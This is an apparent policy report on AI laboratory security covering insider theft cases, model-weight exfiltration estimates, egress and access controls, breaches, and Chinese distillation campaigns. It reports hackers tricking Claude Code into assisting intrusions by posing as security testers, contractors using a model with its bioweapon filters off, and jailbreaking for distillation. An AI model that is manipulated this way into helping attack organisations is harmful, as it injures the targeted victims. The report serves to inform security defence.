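OpenAI denies the claims and says it has no need for Apple's secrets. On 27 November it countersued, accusing Apple of taking OpenAI's secrets. According to WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026), the countersuit concerns a man who left Apple for OpenAI, stayed six months and returned to Apple in June. OpenAI alleges that he sent himself dozens of documents about prototypes and presented its projects to Apple executives at Apple's request.

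Neither company has proved its allegations. The disputed secrets mostly concern how to design, make and sell devices, so they reveal little about the security of AI models. The dispute is more useful as evidence about hiring, because a former employer may not learn what departing staff took until a court orders both sides to exchange evidence.

### What laboratories tell their staff

OpenAI was training employees to expect spies before it found the recorder. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, keeps turning up and asks about the employee's work. The Wall Street Journal described the training in an October 2026 report carried by Mint, citing people familiar with the training.

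OpenAI warns that competitors and state-backed groups may offer employees money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them. One story used in training is about an American diplomat in Russia. A foreign spy operation sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with Champagne, then a red-haired woman when he declined, and then a young man.

The company also gives staff more routine advice, such as not wearing its logo outside the office, using privacy screens when working on public transport, and wiping whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. It repeats these reminders on Slack. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about outsiders.

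Such advice is easy to follow and protects information that people speak or write down, but it would have helped less in the cases above. Nobody has alleged that a stranger tricked Li or Tan into giving anything away, and cleaning whiteboards does not stop a colleague from hiding a microphone. Training could still help if it encouraged employees to report odd behaviour, as Jizhong Chen's colleague at Apple did after seeing him take photographs.

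Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Journal that employers tend to check people's identity and then trust them, so they miss threats that develop later. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but the cases support it. Li was an early employee whom xAI wanted to keep, and Tan had been a senior executive at Apple.

Stricter rules can also affect people who are not spies. On the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information. According to CNA, the researchers argued that such abrupt dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising safety concerns.

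### Who stood to gain

| Case | Alleged beneficiary | What the person or company allegedly took | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Unknown; contacts with Saudi officials | Recordings of meetings and a photograph of a confidential document | Not-guilty plea; trial due on 20 January 2027 |
| Li, xAI | OpenAI | Source code and other secrets behind Grok | Restraining order against Li in September 2025; suit against OpenAI dismissed in June 2026 |
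| Apple's suit | OpenAI | 481 claimed trade secrets, mostly about hardware | Pending in December 2026 |
| OpenAI's countersuit | Apple | Documents about prototypes | Filed in November 2026 |

None of these four disputes involves an alleged Chinese recipient. Three concern an American rival. In the fourth the beneficiary is unknown, and if a foreign government was behind it, the evidence so far points to Saudi Arabia. Sorting the cases by the nationality of the accused would wrongly count Li's as a Chinese case.

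The tally is incomplete, and it cannot show that China is a smaller threat than American competitors. Lawsuits overstate the share of thefts that benefit those competitors. Apple and xAI could see where their employees were going and sue in a nearby court, but a company whose secrets went to a Chinese intelligence agency might never find out, or might tell only the FBI.

The cases weaken an argument for security that rests on China alone. A laboratory needs to know who is copying its code and who enters its executives' meeting rooms, whichever country or company might benefit. Checks aimed only at Chinese citizens would have missed Alfozan, a Saudi with permanent residence.

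Theft by a domestic rival is a weaker argument for government requirements than theft by a foreign intelligence agency, because the domestic theft is mainly a private loss and the courts offer a remedy. An American court could not easily make a foreign agency return a training method. Apple, by contrast, can ask a judge for damages over the secrets it says its former employees stole, and OpenAI has voluntarily agreed not to use them.

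Leaks between American companies can still help foreign states. Once a rival has a stolen training method, a spy can take it from whichever company has weaker security.

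## From copied documents to stolen model weights

The people in these cases allegedly took documents, source code, circuit boards and recordings. Advocates of tighter security often argue that if an ordinary employee could copy a company's files unnoticed, a state could surely steal its models. Court records support the premise, but the conclusion also depends on how companies store weights, how a thief would move them and how well the defences hold against skilled intruders, and a case like Ding's provides very little evidence about these.

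### What Ding's copying shows

Google discovered Ding's main uploads about 19 months after they began, and only because of an outside tip. It had also missed his second job and his start-up. So an employee can break a company's rules for a long time before the company notices, and it may not know whom else he works for.

Anthropic also needed an outside tip to discover unauthorised use of its models in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to the models and used them outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the access had been possible for several weeks.

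The contractors could query the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic was able to cut off their access the same day. A company cannot stop someone who has the weights from using the model.

Neither case shows whether an insider could have reached the weights. Prosecutors' accounts of Ding's case mention no attempt to obtain Gemini's weights. Google might have stopped such an attempt at once, or it might have missed that too. Likewise, if Google had caught Ding in his first week, that would not have shown that its models were safe from a state's hackers.

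Ding's files described the machines on which Google trains and runs its models, and knowing how those machines fit together could help an intruder steal model weights. Nobody has shown that an intruder used his files this way, but the risk is a reason for a laboratory to guard descriptions of its infrastructure more closely than ordinary internal papers.

### How long a copy takes to send

Model weights can take up far more storage than documents. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, fills one terabyte if the company stores each parameter in one byte. Prosecutors counted about 14,000 pages in Ding's uploads. At an assumed 100 kilobytes per page, the uploads would come to 1.4 gigabytes, and the model would be about 700 times that size. Pages full of screenshots might be ten times larger, but the model would still be about 70 times the size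 of the uploads.

A byte is eight bits, so one terabyte is eight trillion bits. A fast office connection carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second and takes 8,000 seconds to send that much. The table gives the times for slower connections and smaller files.

| What someone sends | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 0.5 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 2 hours 13 minutes | 9 days | 6 months |
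| All of Ding's uploads, 14,000 pages | 1.4 gigabytes | 11 seconds | 19 minutes | 6 hours |
| The pages with alleged trade secrets, 2,425 pages | 243 megabytes | 2 seconds | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
| A ten-page description of a training method | 1 megabyte | Under a hundredth of a second | Under 1 second | 16 seconds |

A thief could send the weights over the fast connection overnight, with hours to spare. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take nine days, giving the company that long to notice something odd and cut the connection. The same limit would hardly slow the theft of documents.

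Ding spread his uploads over about a year. Assuming the same page size, he averaged about four megabytes a day, which would not stand out among an office worker's ordinary emails and attachments. Someone stealing a terabyte of weights over a year would have to send 2.7 gigabytes every day, nearly twice Ding's entire collection. An alarm based on volume therefore has a good chance of catching the theft of weights but almost no chance of catching the theft of documents.

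Model weights can leak despite their size. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Limiting how fast data can leave a network protects only the copies stored on that network. Meta had already given its model's weights to outside researchers, so limits on its own network could not have prevented the leak.

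### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic has described in unusual detail how it uses this difference in size. In May 2025, it released its model Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Security systems can block a connection that carries an unusual amount of data.

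Anthropic called these controls preliminary. It expected eventually to set the limits so low that stealing weights unnoticed would be "very difficult", even for an attacker who had taken over much of its network. It published no figures for the limits, which is sensible but means outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above with real numbers. Anthropic also found that setting limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect other kinds of intrusion.

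A company that sells access to a model can't block all outgoing traffic, because the answers have to reach customers. If a popular service wrote a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, it would send out four terabytes of text, four times the size of the example model. A single cap on all traffic would therefore have to be far too high to protect the weights. The company has to separate the route that carries answers from every other route, limit the others to very low speeds, and check that only answers leave by the first. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that confirms whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. Its main purpose is to reveal tampering with the model, but a check of this kind could help here too.

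Other controls restrict who can access the weights. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic added in its February 2026 Risk Report that its systems prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter, and reject requests from unapproved devices and network locations even when the password is valid. These controls address Ding's method fairly directly, though they protect weights rather than documents.

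Anthropic's own published ASL-3 standard supports the advocates' argument about China much better than the Ding case does. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but Anthropic excluded states that target the company specifically and insiders whom a state has compromised. It also excluded what it calls sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have access to systems that process weights or can request it. Requiring a second person's approval makes theft harder for them as well, but Anthropic did not claim that its defences would stop them.

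Laboratories often keep weights on cloud companies' computers, which creates a further difficulty. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a model's weights can be no safer than the provider that hosts them. Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a dishonest engineer at one of those companies might be a threat to Anthropic. Anthropic said in its 2025 report that partners must apply equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. That requirement is reasonable, but a laboratory can check its own staff more easily than another company's.

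An air-gapped system, which has no connection to outside networks, is a stricter measure than a speed limit. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might one day need such systems for its weights, but in May 2026 it was "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to put systems that run models into isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical security those environments would also need.

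OpenAI has taken a similar approach. It keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which cites the Financial Times.

Even a laboratory that did all this might not be able to hold off a determined state alone. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reached that view in *AI Security Priorities* after consulting more than 20 leaders and specialists. Their list of the ten most important projects included tamper-resistant hardware to hold a model's weights and protect them from theft. If such hardware worked, a thief inside the network could still misuse the model for a while but would find it much harder to steal the weights. Some of the contributors work for a company that sells security services to laboratories, a conflict of interest the paper discloses.

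### Secrets that fit on a few pages

Limits on outgoing data do little to protect a training method that fits on ten pages or in an engineer's memory. RAND chose to concentrate on weights for a similar reason. Even a model's architecture is far smaller than its weights, and many more employees need to know it to do their jobs. Weights are therefore easier to secure, but their theft would not necessarily do the most harm.

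If a competitor can already train large models, losing methods to it may well be more serious than losing weights. If a Chinese company with 100,000 chips steals a method that halves the computing power needed for a given result, its next training run can achieve what would otherwise have taken 200,000 chips. Stolen weights would not make its own training more efficient. A chip shortage makes the method more attractive, since the company cannot easily buy the extra chips instead.

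Whether a stolen model is more useful than a stolen training method depends on the thief. A terrorist group could do nothing with an efficient training method, but it might run a stolen model. A government that wanted a hacking tool this month would also prefer the model. And many stolen documents, including Ding's, contain nothing as widely useful as a general training method.

Algorithmic secrets are the hardest asset to guard, but companies' public commitments focus mainly on weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by a research organisation that tests AI models, found provisions on weight security in 11 companies' policies. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also focuses on weights, though the company said its wider security programme covers other intellectual property. In February 2026 it listed candidates for ambitious security research, including a project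 to identify its most valuable algorithmic secrets and find a way to give them extra protection. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its plans, shows that the two projects it had started by April were the isolated research environment and the check on where outputs come from. The company may be protecting its algorithmic secrets in ways it does not publish.

One defence is to let fewer people know each secret, which reduces what any one employee can give away. According to The Decoder, OpenAI staff may work only on projects they have clearance for, and while the company was developing its o1 model, only colleagues with access could discuss it. Unlike limits on outgoing data, this restricts what researchers can discuss with people on other projects, and those conversations often improve their work.

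Small files can also leak by accident. In early 2026 an Anthropic publishing system made new files public by default, and outsiders found a draft blog post about Claude Mythos and internal comparisons of its test results. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* attributed the leak to human error. The material revealed what the model could do, which is much less useful to a rival than how Anthropic built it, but the same kind of mistake could expose a page about training.

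### A stolen model without enough chips

A shortage of chips limits a thief who has the weights more when the thief wants to serve more people. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model costs at most half a cent per thousand tokens. By that rough measure, an intelligence agency whose staff and software used 100 million tokens a day, or about 75 million words, would spend up to $500 a day. A company with 100 million customers who each used 10,000 tokens a day would spend up to $5 million a day and need roughly 10,000 times as much computing power. A larger model may cost more to run than RAND assumed, but that would raise both figures by the same proportion.

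Export controls on chips therefore work best against a company trying to build a mass-market business on a stolen model. They are much less effective against an agency that wants to use the model to search for software flaws or write convincing false messages, because a few dozen chips may be enough for that.

Removing the model's safeguards should not take many chips either. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report that further training would likely remove the safeguards easily, and that tests of a model's safeguards might be difficult or impossible to pass once its weights were public.

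Chips matter more if the thief wants to use the model for AI research, the use that most worried Aschenbrenner. A capable model might propose hundreds of experiments in a day, but experiments on large models need large clusters. A country with few chips would get fewer research results from the stolen model than its American owner does. It would still get some, especially if the model found ways to use the available chips more efficiently.

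### How fast stolen weights go out of date

A stolen model gives a competitor an advantage only until the competitor could have built or downloaded something as good. If Chinese developers are six months behind, stealing the weights of today's best American model puts them at most six months ahead of their own schedule, minus the time they spend setting it up. After that, the theft has saved them money but no longer gives them anything they would otherwise lack.

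This makes limits on outgoing data more useful than they first appear, because a limit only has to make copying take longer than the weights stay valuable. At half a megabit a second, the one-terabyte model takes about six months to send, and by then the advantage in this example would have expired. This calculation assumes that the limit covers every way out, and a company would want a wide margin for error. But rapid progress helps the defender, because the sooner a model goes out of date, the less the company has to restrict outgoing data.

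Laboratories do not release all their models, which complicates the estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that it planned to keep for its own use. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model scored only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could replace the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A thief who took the internal model instead of the released one would therefore gain about a month by the general index, but could gain much more if the aim was to automate research. thezvi suspected that the index understated the model's capabilities because Anthropic had not trained it for general use.

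The danger from a stolen model fades more slowly than the competitive advantage it gives. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to in three years, even if newer models have far surpassed it. It adds less risk once equally capable models are free to download, but nothing guarantees that defences will have improved by then. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) treated the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor as one of three emergencies for which the US government should plan. They warned that such a theft could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond to other threats from the model, and wanted protection in place before developers build sufficiently capable systems. If officials find a dangerous flaw in a model that only its developer holds, they can ask the developer to fix the flaw or switch the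 model off, but the developer has no control over a stolen copy.

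## Network intrusions and distillation reported by companies

AI companies have also reported that outsiders tried to take their technology, either by breaking into networks or by distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers from the AI company's model. The break-ins are closer to the theft that advocates of tighter security fear, but companies have described few of them and have blamed China for even fewer. They have much better evidence of distillation by Chinese companies. No disclosed case of either kind gave an outsider a frontier model's weights.

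### The breach of OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's technology from an online forum for employees. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times article that revealed the breach. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data.

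China Daily (2024) reported that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. According to Fortune (2024), they did not inform the FBI. OpenAI therefore reached its view without help from the agency best placed to check it. The hacker may have had a sponsor the company missed, but no published evidence links the hacker to China.

Aschenbrenner, who was still working at OpenAI, brought the breach into the debate about China. He sent the board a memo warning that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. If a lone hacker could read researchers' discussions, an intelligence agency probably could too. But the breach, like Ding's copying, is little evidence of how well the company protected its models.

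Accounts also differ on how much the hacker learned. Toner told the Senate that the hacker had extracted algorithmic secrets, but ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reported that the breach was not believed to have exposed any algorithms, training data or results. Both could be roughly right if employees mentioned which methods were working without describing them in full.

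### Phishing, and a breach at a supplier

The clearest public case of China-linked hackers targeting a frontier laboratory is a 2024 attempt against OpenAI. The group known as SweetSpecter sent employees phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening harmful files or giving up passwords. The hackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed customer support, according to Fiegerman (2024) in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*. They wrote to both personal and work addresses, and OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) described the attempt as unsuccessful.

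OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) relied partly on an assessment from "a credible source" in attributing the emails to a "suspected China-based adversary". The Washington Times (2024) reported that the unnamed source's security team had seen the group sending them. The hackers were also targeting governments around the world, which fits intelligence gathering better than commercial theft. But OpenAI did not connect the group to any particular Chinese agency, and because the emails fooled nobody, they are little evidence of how well the company's other defences would have worked.

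Hackers were far more successful in April 2026 against Mercor, which supplies data to AI laboratories. Toner testified that they took four terabytes of data, much of it probably useful for training advanced models. Thieves would need to remove roughly that much data to copy a leading model. However, Mercor may not have had limits on outgoing data comparable to those Anthropic describes for its model weights, and Toner did not say that the hackers were Chinese.

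### Hackers who use AI models as tools

SweetSpecter also used OpenAI's models to look for software flaws and write code. Hackers who do this are misusing a product, much as they might misuse a search engine, and need not take anything from the company that makes it. Reports on AI and Chinese hacking often cover both such misuse and theft from AI companies, so the two are easy to confuse.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. They got Claude to help by pretending to carry out legitimate security tests. The disclosure is evidence that Chinese state hackers find American models useful, but Anthropic did not report losing any secrets of its own.

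Google found similar behaviour among users of its Gemini models. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a Chinese group called APT31 posed as a security researcher and used Gemini to plan tests of weaknesses in specific American targets. Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week for help with its code. Google disabled the accounts and other assets it linked to both groups.

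Google Threat Intelligence Group also wrote that during 2025 it had seen no "direct attacks on frontier models" by the state-backed hackers and propaganda groups it tracks. This is one of the few published statements on such attacks from a company with a large security team, and it does not support the idea that they are constant. But Google could report only what it detected, and its wording may not cover an ordinary break-in to an office network, which could expose training methods without an attack on a model.

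Google can close an account, and Gemini refused some of UNC795's requests, so these hackers have a reason to want a copy of the model's weights. But they may not think stealing the weights is worth the effort if they can easily open another account.

### What distillation can transfer

Toner testified that distillation today is mostly a way to produce training data. For example, a Chinese developer whose language model is weak at programming could send an American model 100,000 programming problems, keep the solutions that work, and train its own model on them. The developer could also have the American model grade the weaker model's answers, and use the grades to decide which behaviour to reinforce.

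Distillation can make a developer's model better at programming, but the model still has its own architecture and weights, and the developer needs its own chips, data and engineers to build it. Toner told senators that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but cannot "steal" a model wholesale. A distiller gets only the abilities it thinks to ask for and manages to teach its own model.

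Laboratories also distil their own models. For example, Google's fast, cheap Gemini Flash models come from larger Gemini models. Academics distil commercial models, and companies generally accept this if the result will not compete with them. The American complaint is that Chinese competitors distil American models without permission. Toner treated that as a breach of contract, but added that a court might see it as improperly acquiring a trade secret if it let a rival recreate a laboratory's training data.

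### The companies' accusations

The dispute became public in early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that it had investigated DeepSeek, among other companies, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Mahmood told the House China committee in 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack, and noted that DeepSeek's paper described using external data. Such data can come from many places, so that description alone does not show that DeepSeek took it from OpenAI.

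On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American research. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences. It based part of its case on an internal review of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, responded by attributing the conduct to the Chinese Communist Party, whose playbook he said was to "steal, copy, and kill", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

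Google published its own findings the same day. In one campaign, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it recognised the attempt as it happened and protected the model's internal reasoning. Toner and Mahmood both listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms, but in its report Google blamed distillation on companies and researchers "globally", without singling out China. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) described the report as a self-assessment that cast Google as both victim and hero.

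Anthropic gave the most detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Anthropic's main grounds for blaming it |
|---|---|---|---|
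| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

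DeepSeek attracts most of the political attention but accounts for less than 1% of these exchanges, while MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths. The totals cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service. DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models or hidden its activity better.

The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore had to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical requests, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Many of the accounts belonged to proxy services, which resell access to American models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers.

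The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the Chinese models improved. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the three developers collected about 12 billion words, well under 1% of the trillions of words in a frontier model's training data. But developers use such material mainly late in training, to teach particular skills, and at that stage a much smaller amount of good data can make a large difference.

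Anthropic claimed that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and used this claim to defend chip export controls, which it had long supported. The logs can record that a developer collected answers, but they don't measure how much those answers improved its model. Toner doubted that distillation was the main reason for the progress.

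Anthropic also did not allege that the Chinese state had directed the campaigns. DeepSeek sought politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, but it would have wanted these even without state direction, because any company that offers a chatbot in China has to keep it within the censors' limits.

### What Washington alleged and how Beijing replied

The White House took up the accusation in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate campaigns to distil American models. He wrote that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions (ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"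 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios also said the resulting models appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. China's embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

Some press coverage misreported the accusation. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models. Kratsios had described people asking a model questions through accounts they should not have had. Readers could reasonably have concluded that thieves had taken the models themselves.

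On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued joint advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They also alleged that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reported that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

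The agencies wrote that all this had likely happened "with Chinese government awareness". The attribution passage repeats this judgement without explaining the basis for it. Awareness also implies little, because American companies had been making these accusations publicly since early 2025 and Chinese officials who read the news would have known of them. It does not mean that the government ordered, paid for or helped with the distillation. Toner had asked in April whether Chinese companies were coordinating their efforts, "with or without assistance from the government", and had urged the FBI and intelligence agencies to find out. The attribution published five months later did not settle whether the government had assisted them.

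The details of the advisory also need careful reading. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. It later updated both models, which may explain the list, but the stated period would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so nobody would need a fraudulent account to use it. The agencies also reported that MiniMax used Claude Code to write its own software, which is the product's normal purpose, though MiniMax did not have permission.

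None of this undermines the central accusation, which is consistent with Anthropic's evidence, but it does make it harder to accept the advisory's boldest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. At the $15 per million tokens Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4's answers, even ten billion tokens would have cost $150,000. The agencies presumably meant what DeepSeek would have spent to create equally good data itself, which is much harder to estimate.

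China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quoted a spokesperson who called distillation a "common practice" and accused Washington of double standards, since American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory had "provided no evidence". Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately respond, according to an Associated Press report carried in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims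 of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

Beijing's complaint about double standards has some basis, since Engadget noted that Elon Musk had admitted in court that xAI trained models on OpenAI's output. But the ministry's comparison with Chinese models is weaker than it looks, because Chinese developers give away their models' weights and often allow others to build on them. Pointing out that other companies also distil models does not answer Anthropic's complaint, which is as much about false accounts and proxies as about distillation itself.

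A team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences jailbroke several Chinese models and looked for signs of foreign origin, according to an article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. These answers suggest distillation, but the internet is full of text written by ChatGPT and Claude, and a developer that collects web pages for training will pick some of it up without querying either model. The article also noted that some of the distillation may not have been adversarial.

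### Why distillation is poor evidence of weight theft

Distillation is better documented than any other way of taking technology from AI laboratories because it happens on their own services. A company can record every question and answer, and compare payment details and network addresses across thousands of accounts. An intruder in its network tries to avoid leaving records, or deletes them. Companies also have more reason to publicise distillation than intrusions. Anthropic could use its findings on distillation to argue for export controls, while OpenAI kept its forum breach from the public for more than a year.

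A distiller does not have to get past the controls around a company's weights, so even good evidence of distillation does not show that the weights are at risk. In the February example, 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would come to about 64 gigabytes of text, all sent through the channel meant for customers. Stopping every such campaign would not prevent a dishonest engineer from stealing the weights.

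If anything, the campaigns suggest that these developers did not have the weights of the models they were querying. A company with a stolen copy of Claude could produce as many answers as its chips allowed, without false accounts or middlemen. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently still depended on Anthropic's service to reach the latest model. This is evidence only about the companies involved, because an intelligence agency might have stolen weights without sharing them with a commercial developer.

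The campaigns are much better evidence of motive. Several Chinese developers wanted the capabilities of American models enough to break the rules on a large scale and hide it. Some might also buy a stolen training method or hire an engineer who brought one. But cheap and fairly low-risk access to a model's answers makes a break-in less attractive. If laboratories shut distillers out, some may look for other ways to get at the models.

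## US government warnings and policy, 2023 to 2026

AI companies can report only the intrusions they notice. Intelligence agencies intercept foreign communications and recruit sources abroad, so they may know of thefts that the victims missed. American officials have warned since 2023 that China wants to steal AI technology, but they have published little evidence about AI in particular. Federal policy mostly leaves laboratories to decide how well to protect their models.

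### The Five Eyes at Stanford

In January 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said in Davos that China was basing its AI programme on "massive troves" of stolen intellectual property and sensitive data, according to The New York Sun's *FBI Chief Sounds Alarm on Communist China’s Artificial Intelligence Drive* (2023). His claim was about the inputs to Chinese AI, and stolen medical records, for example, could help train a model even if nobody had ever stolen an AI system.

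By October Wray was also warning about the theft of AI. On the 17th he appeared at Stanford University with the heads of the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand security services. It was the first joint public appearance by these officials, whose countries share intelligence as the Five Eyes. A transcript from the Hoover Institution (2023) records Mike Burgess of Australia accusing the Chinese government of stealing intellectual property on a scale "unprecedented in human history". Wray said that China had a bigger hacking programme than every other major nation combined, and that it also used insiders and joint ventures to get technology. He said the Chinese were "keenly interested in stealing our AI" because America led the field.

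Wray gave no example of a stolen AI system when he said this. In a television interview that month, he cited a theft from the wind power industry. CBS News' *Global intelligence leaders warn against China's technology theft* described a Chinese company's conviction for stealing turbine technology from another firm, which then lost sales and laid off nearly 700 workers. The Chinese company was Sinovel, and the victim was its supplier, American Superconductor. An engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary had copied its control software. The case shows how badly the theft of source code can hurt its owner, but it is weaker evidence about the Chinese state, since prosecutors charged Sinovel with theft and fraud, not economic espionage.

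Wray also told CBS News that the FBI had about 2,000 active investigations into Chinese government efforts to steal information. They covered many industries, and he did not say how many concerned AI. Some investigations fail. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of such cases, in 2022 after several prosecutions of academics had collapsed. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, said his service had seen over 20,000 disguised approaches on professional networking sites to people in Britain with security clearances or interesting technical jobs. Most approaches probably fail, but a laboratory can warn its staff about them. China rejected the officials' claims as "groundless allegations and smears".

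China's National Intelligence Law applies to the country's organisations and citizens, so it places no duty on a Canadian citizen of Chinese descent. David Vigneault, Canada's intelligence chief, overstated its reach at Stanford when he said that Chinese law forces anyone of Chinese origin, anywhere in the world, to help China's intelligence services. The Chinese authorities can still pressure people abroad through their relatives in China. Wray described a case in which a student in America praised the Tiananmen Square protesters, and security officers visited the student's family in China within a day. He also stressed that the threat came from the Chinese government and not from Chinese Americans, who were often its victims.

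Ding had finished uploading Google's files six months before the Stanford meeting, and Google discovered the main uploads less than three months after it. The chiefs were therefore right that insiders were a danger to American AI companies, although they had no public case to cite at the time. Ding's case has not confirmed what they said about the Chinese government's role in such thefts.

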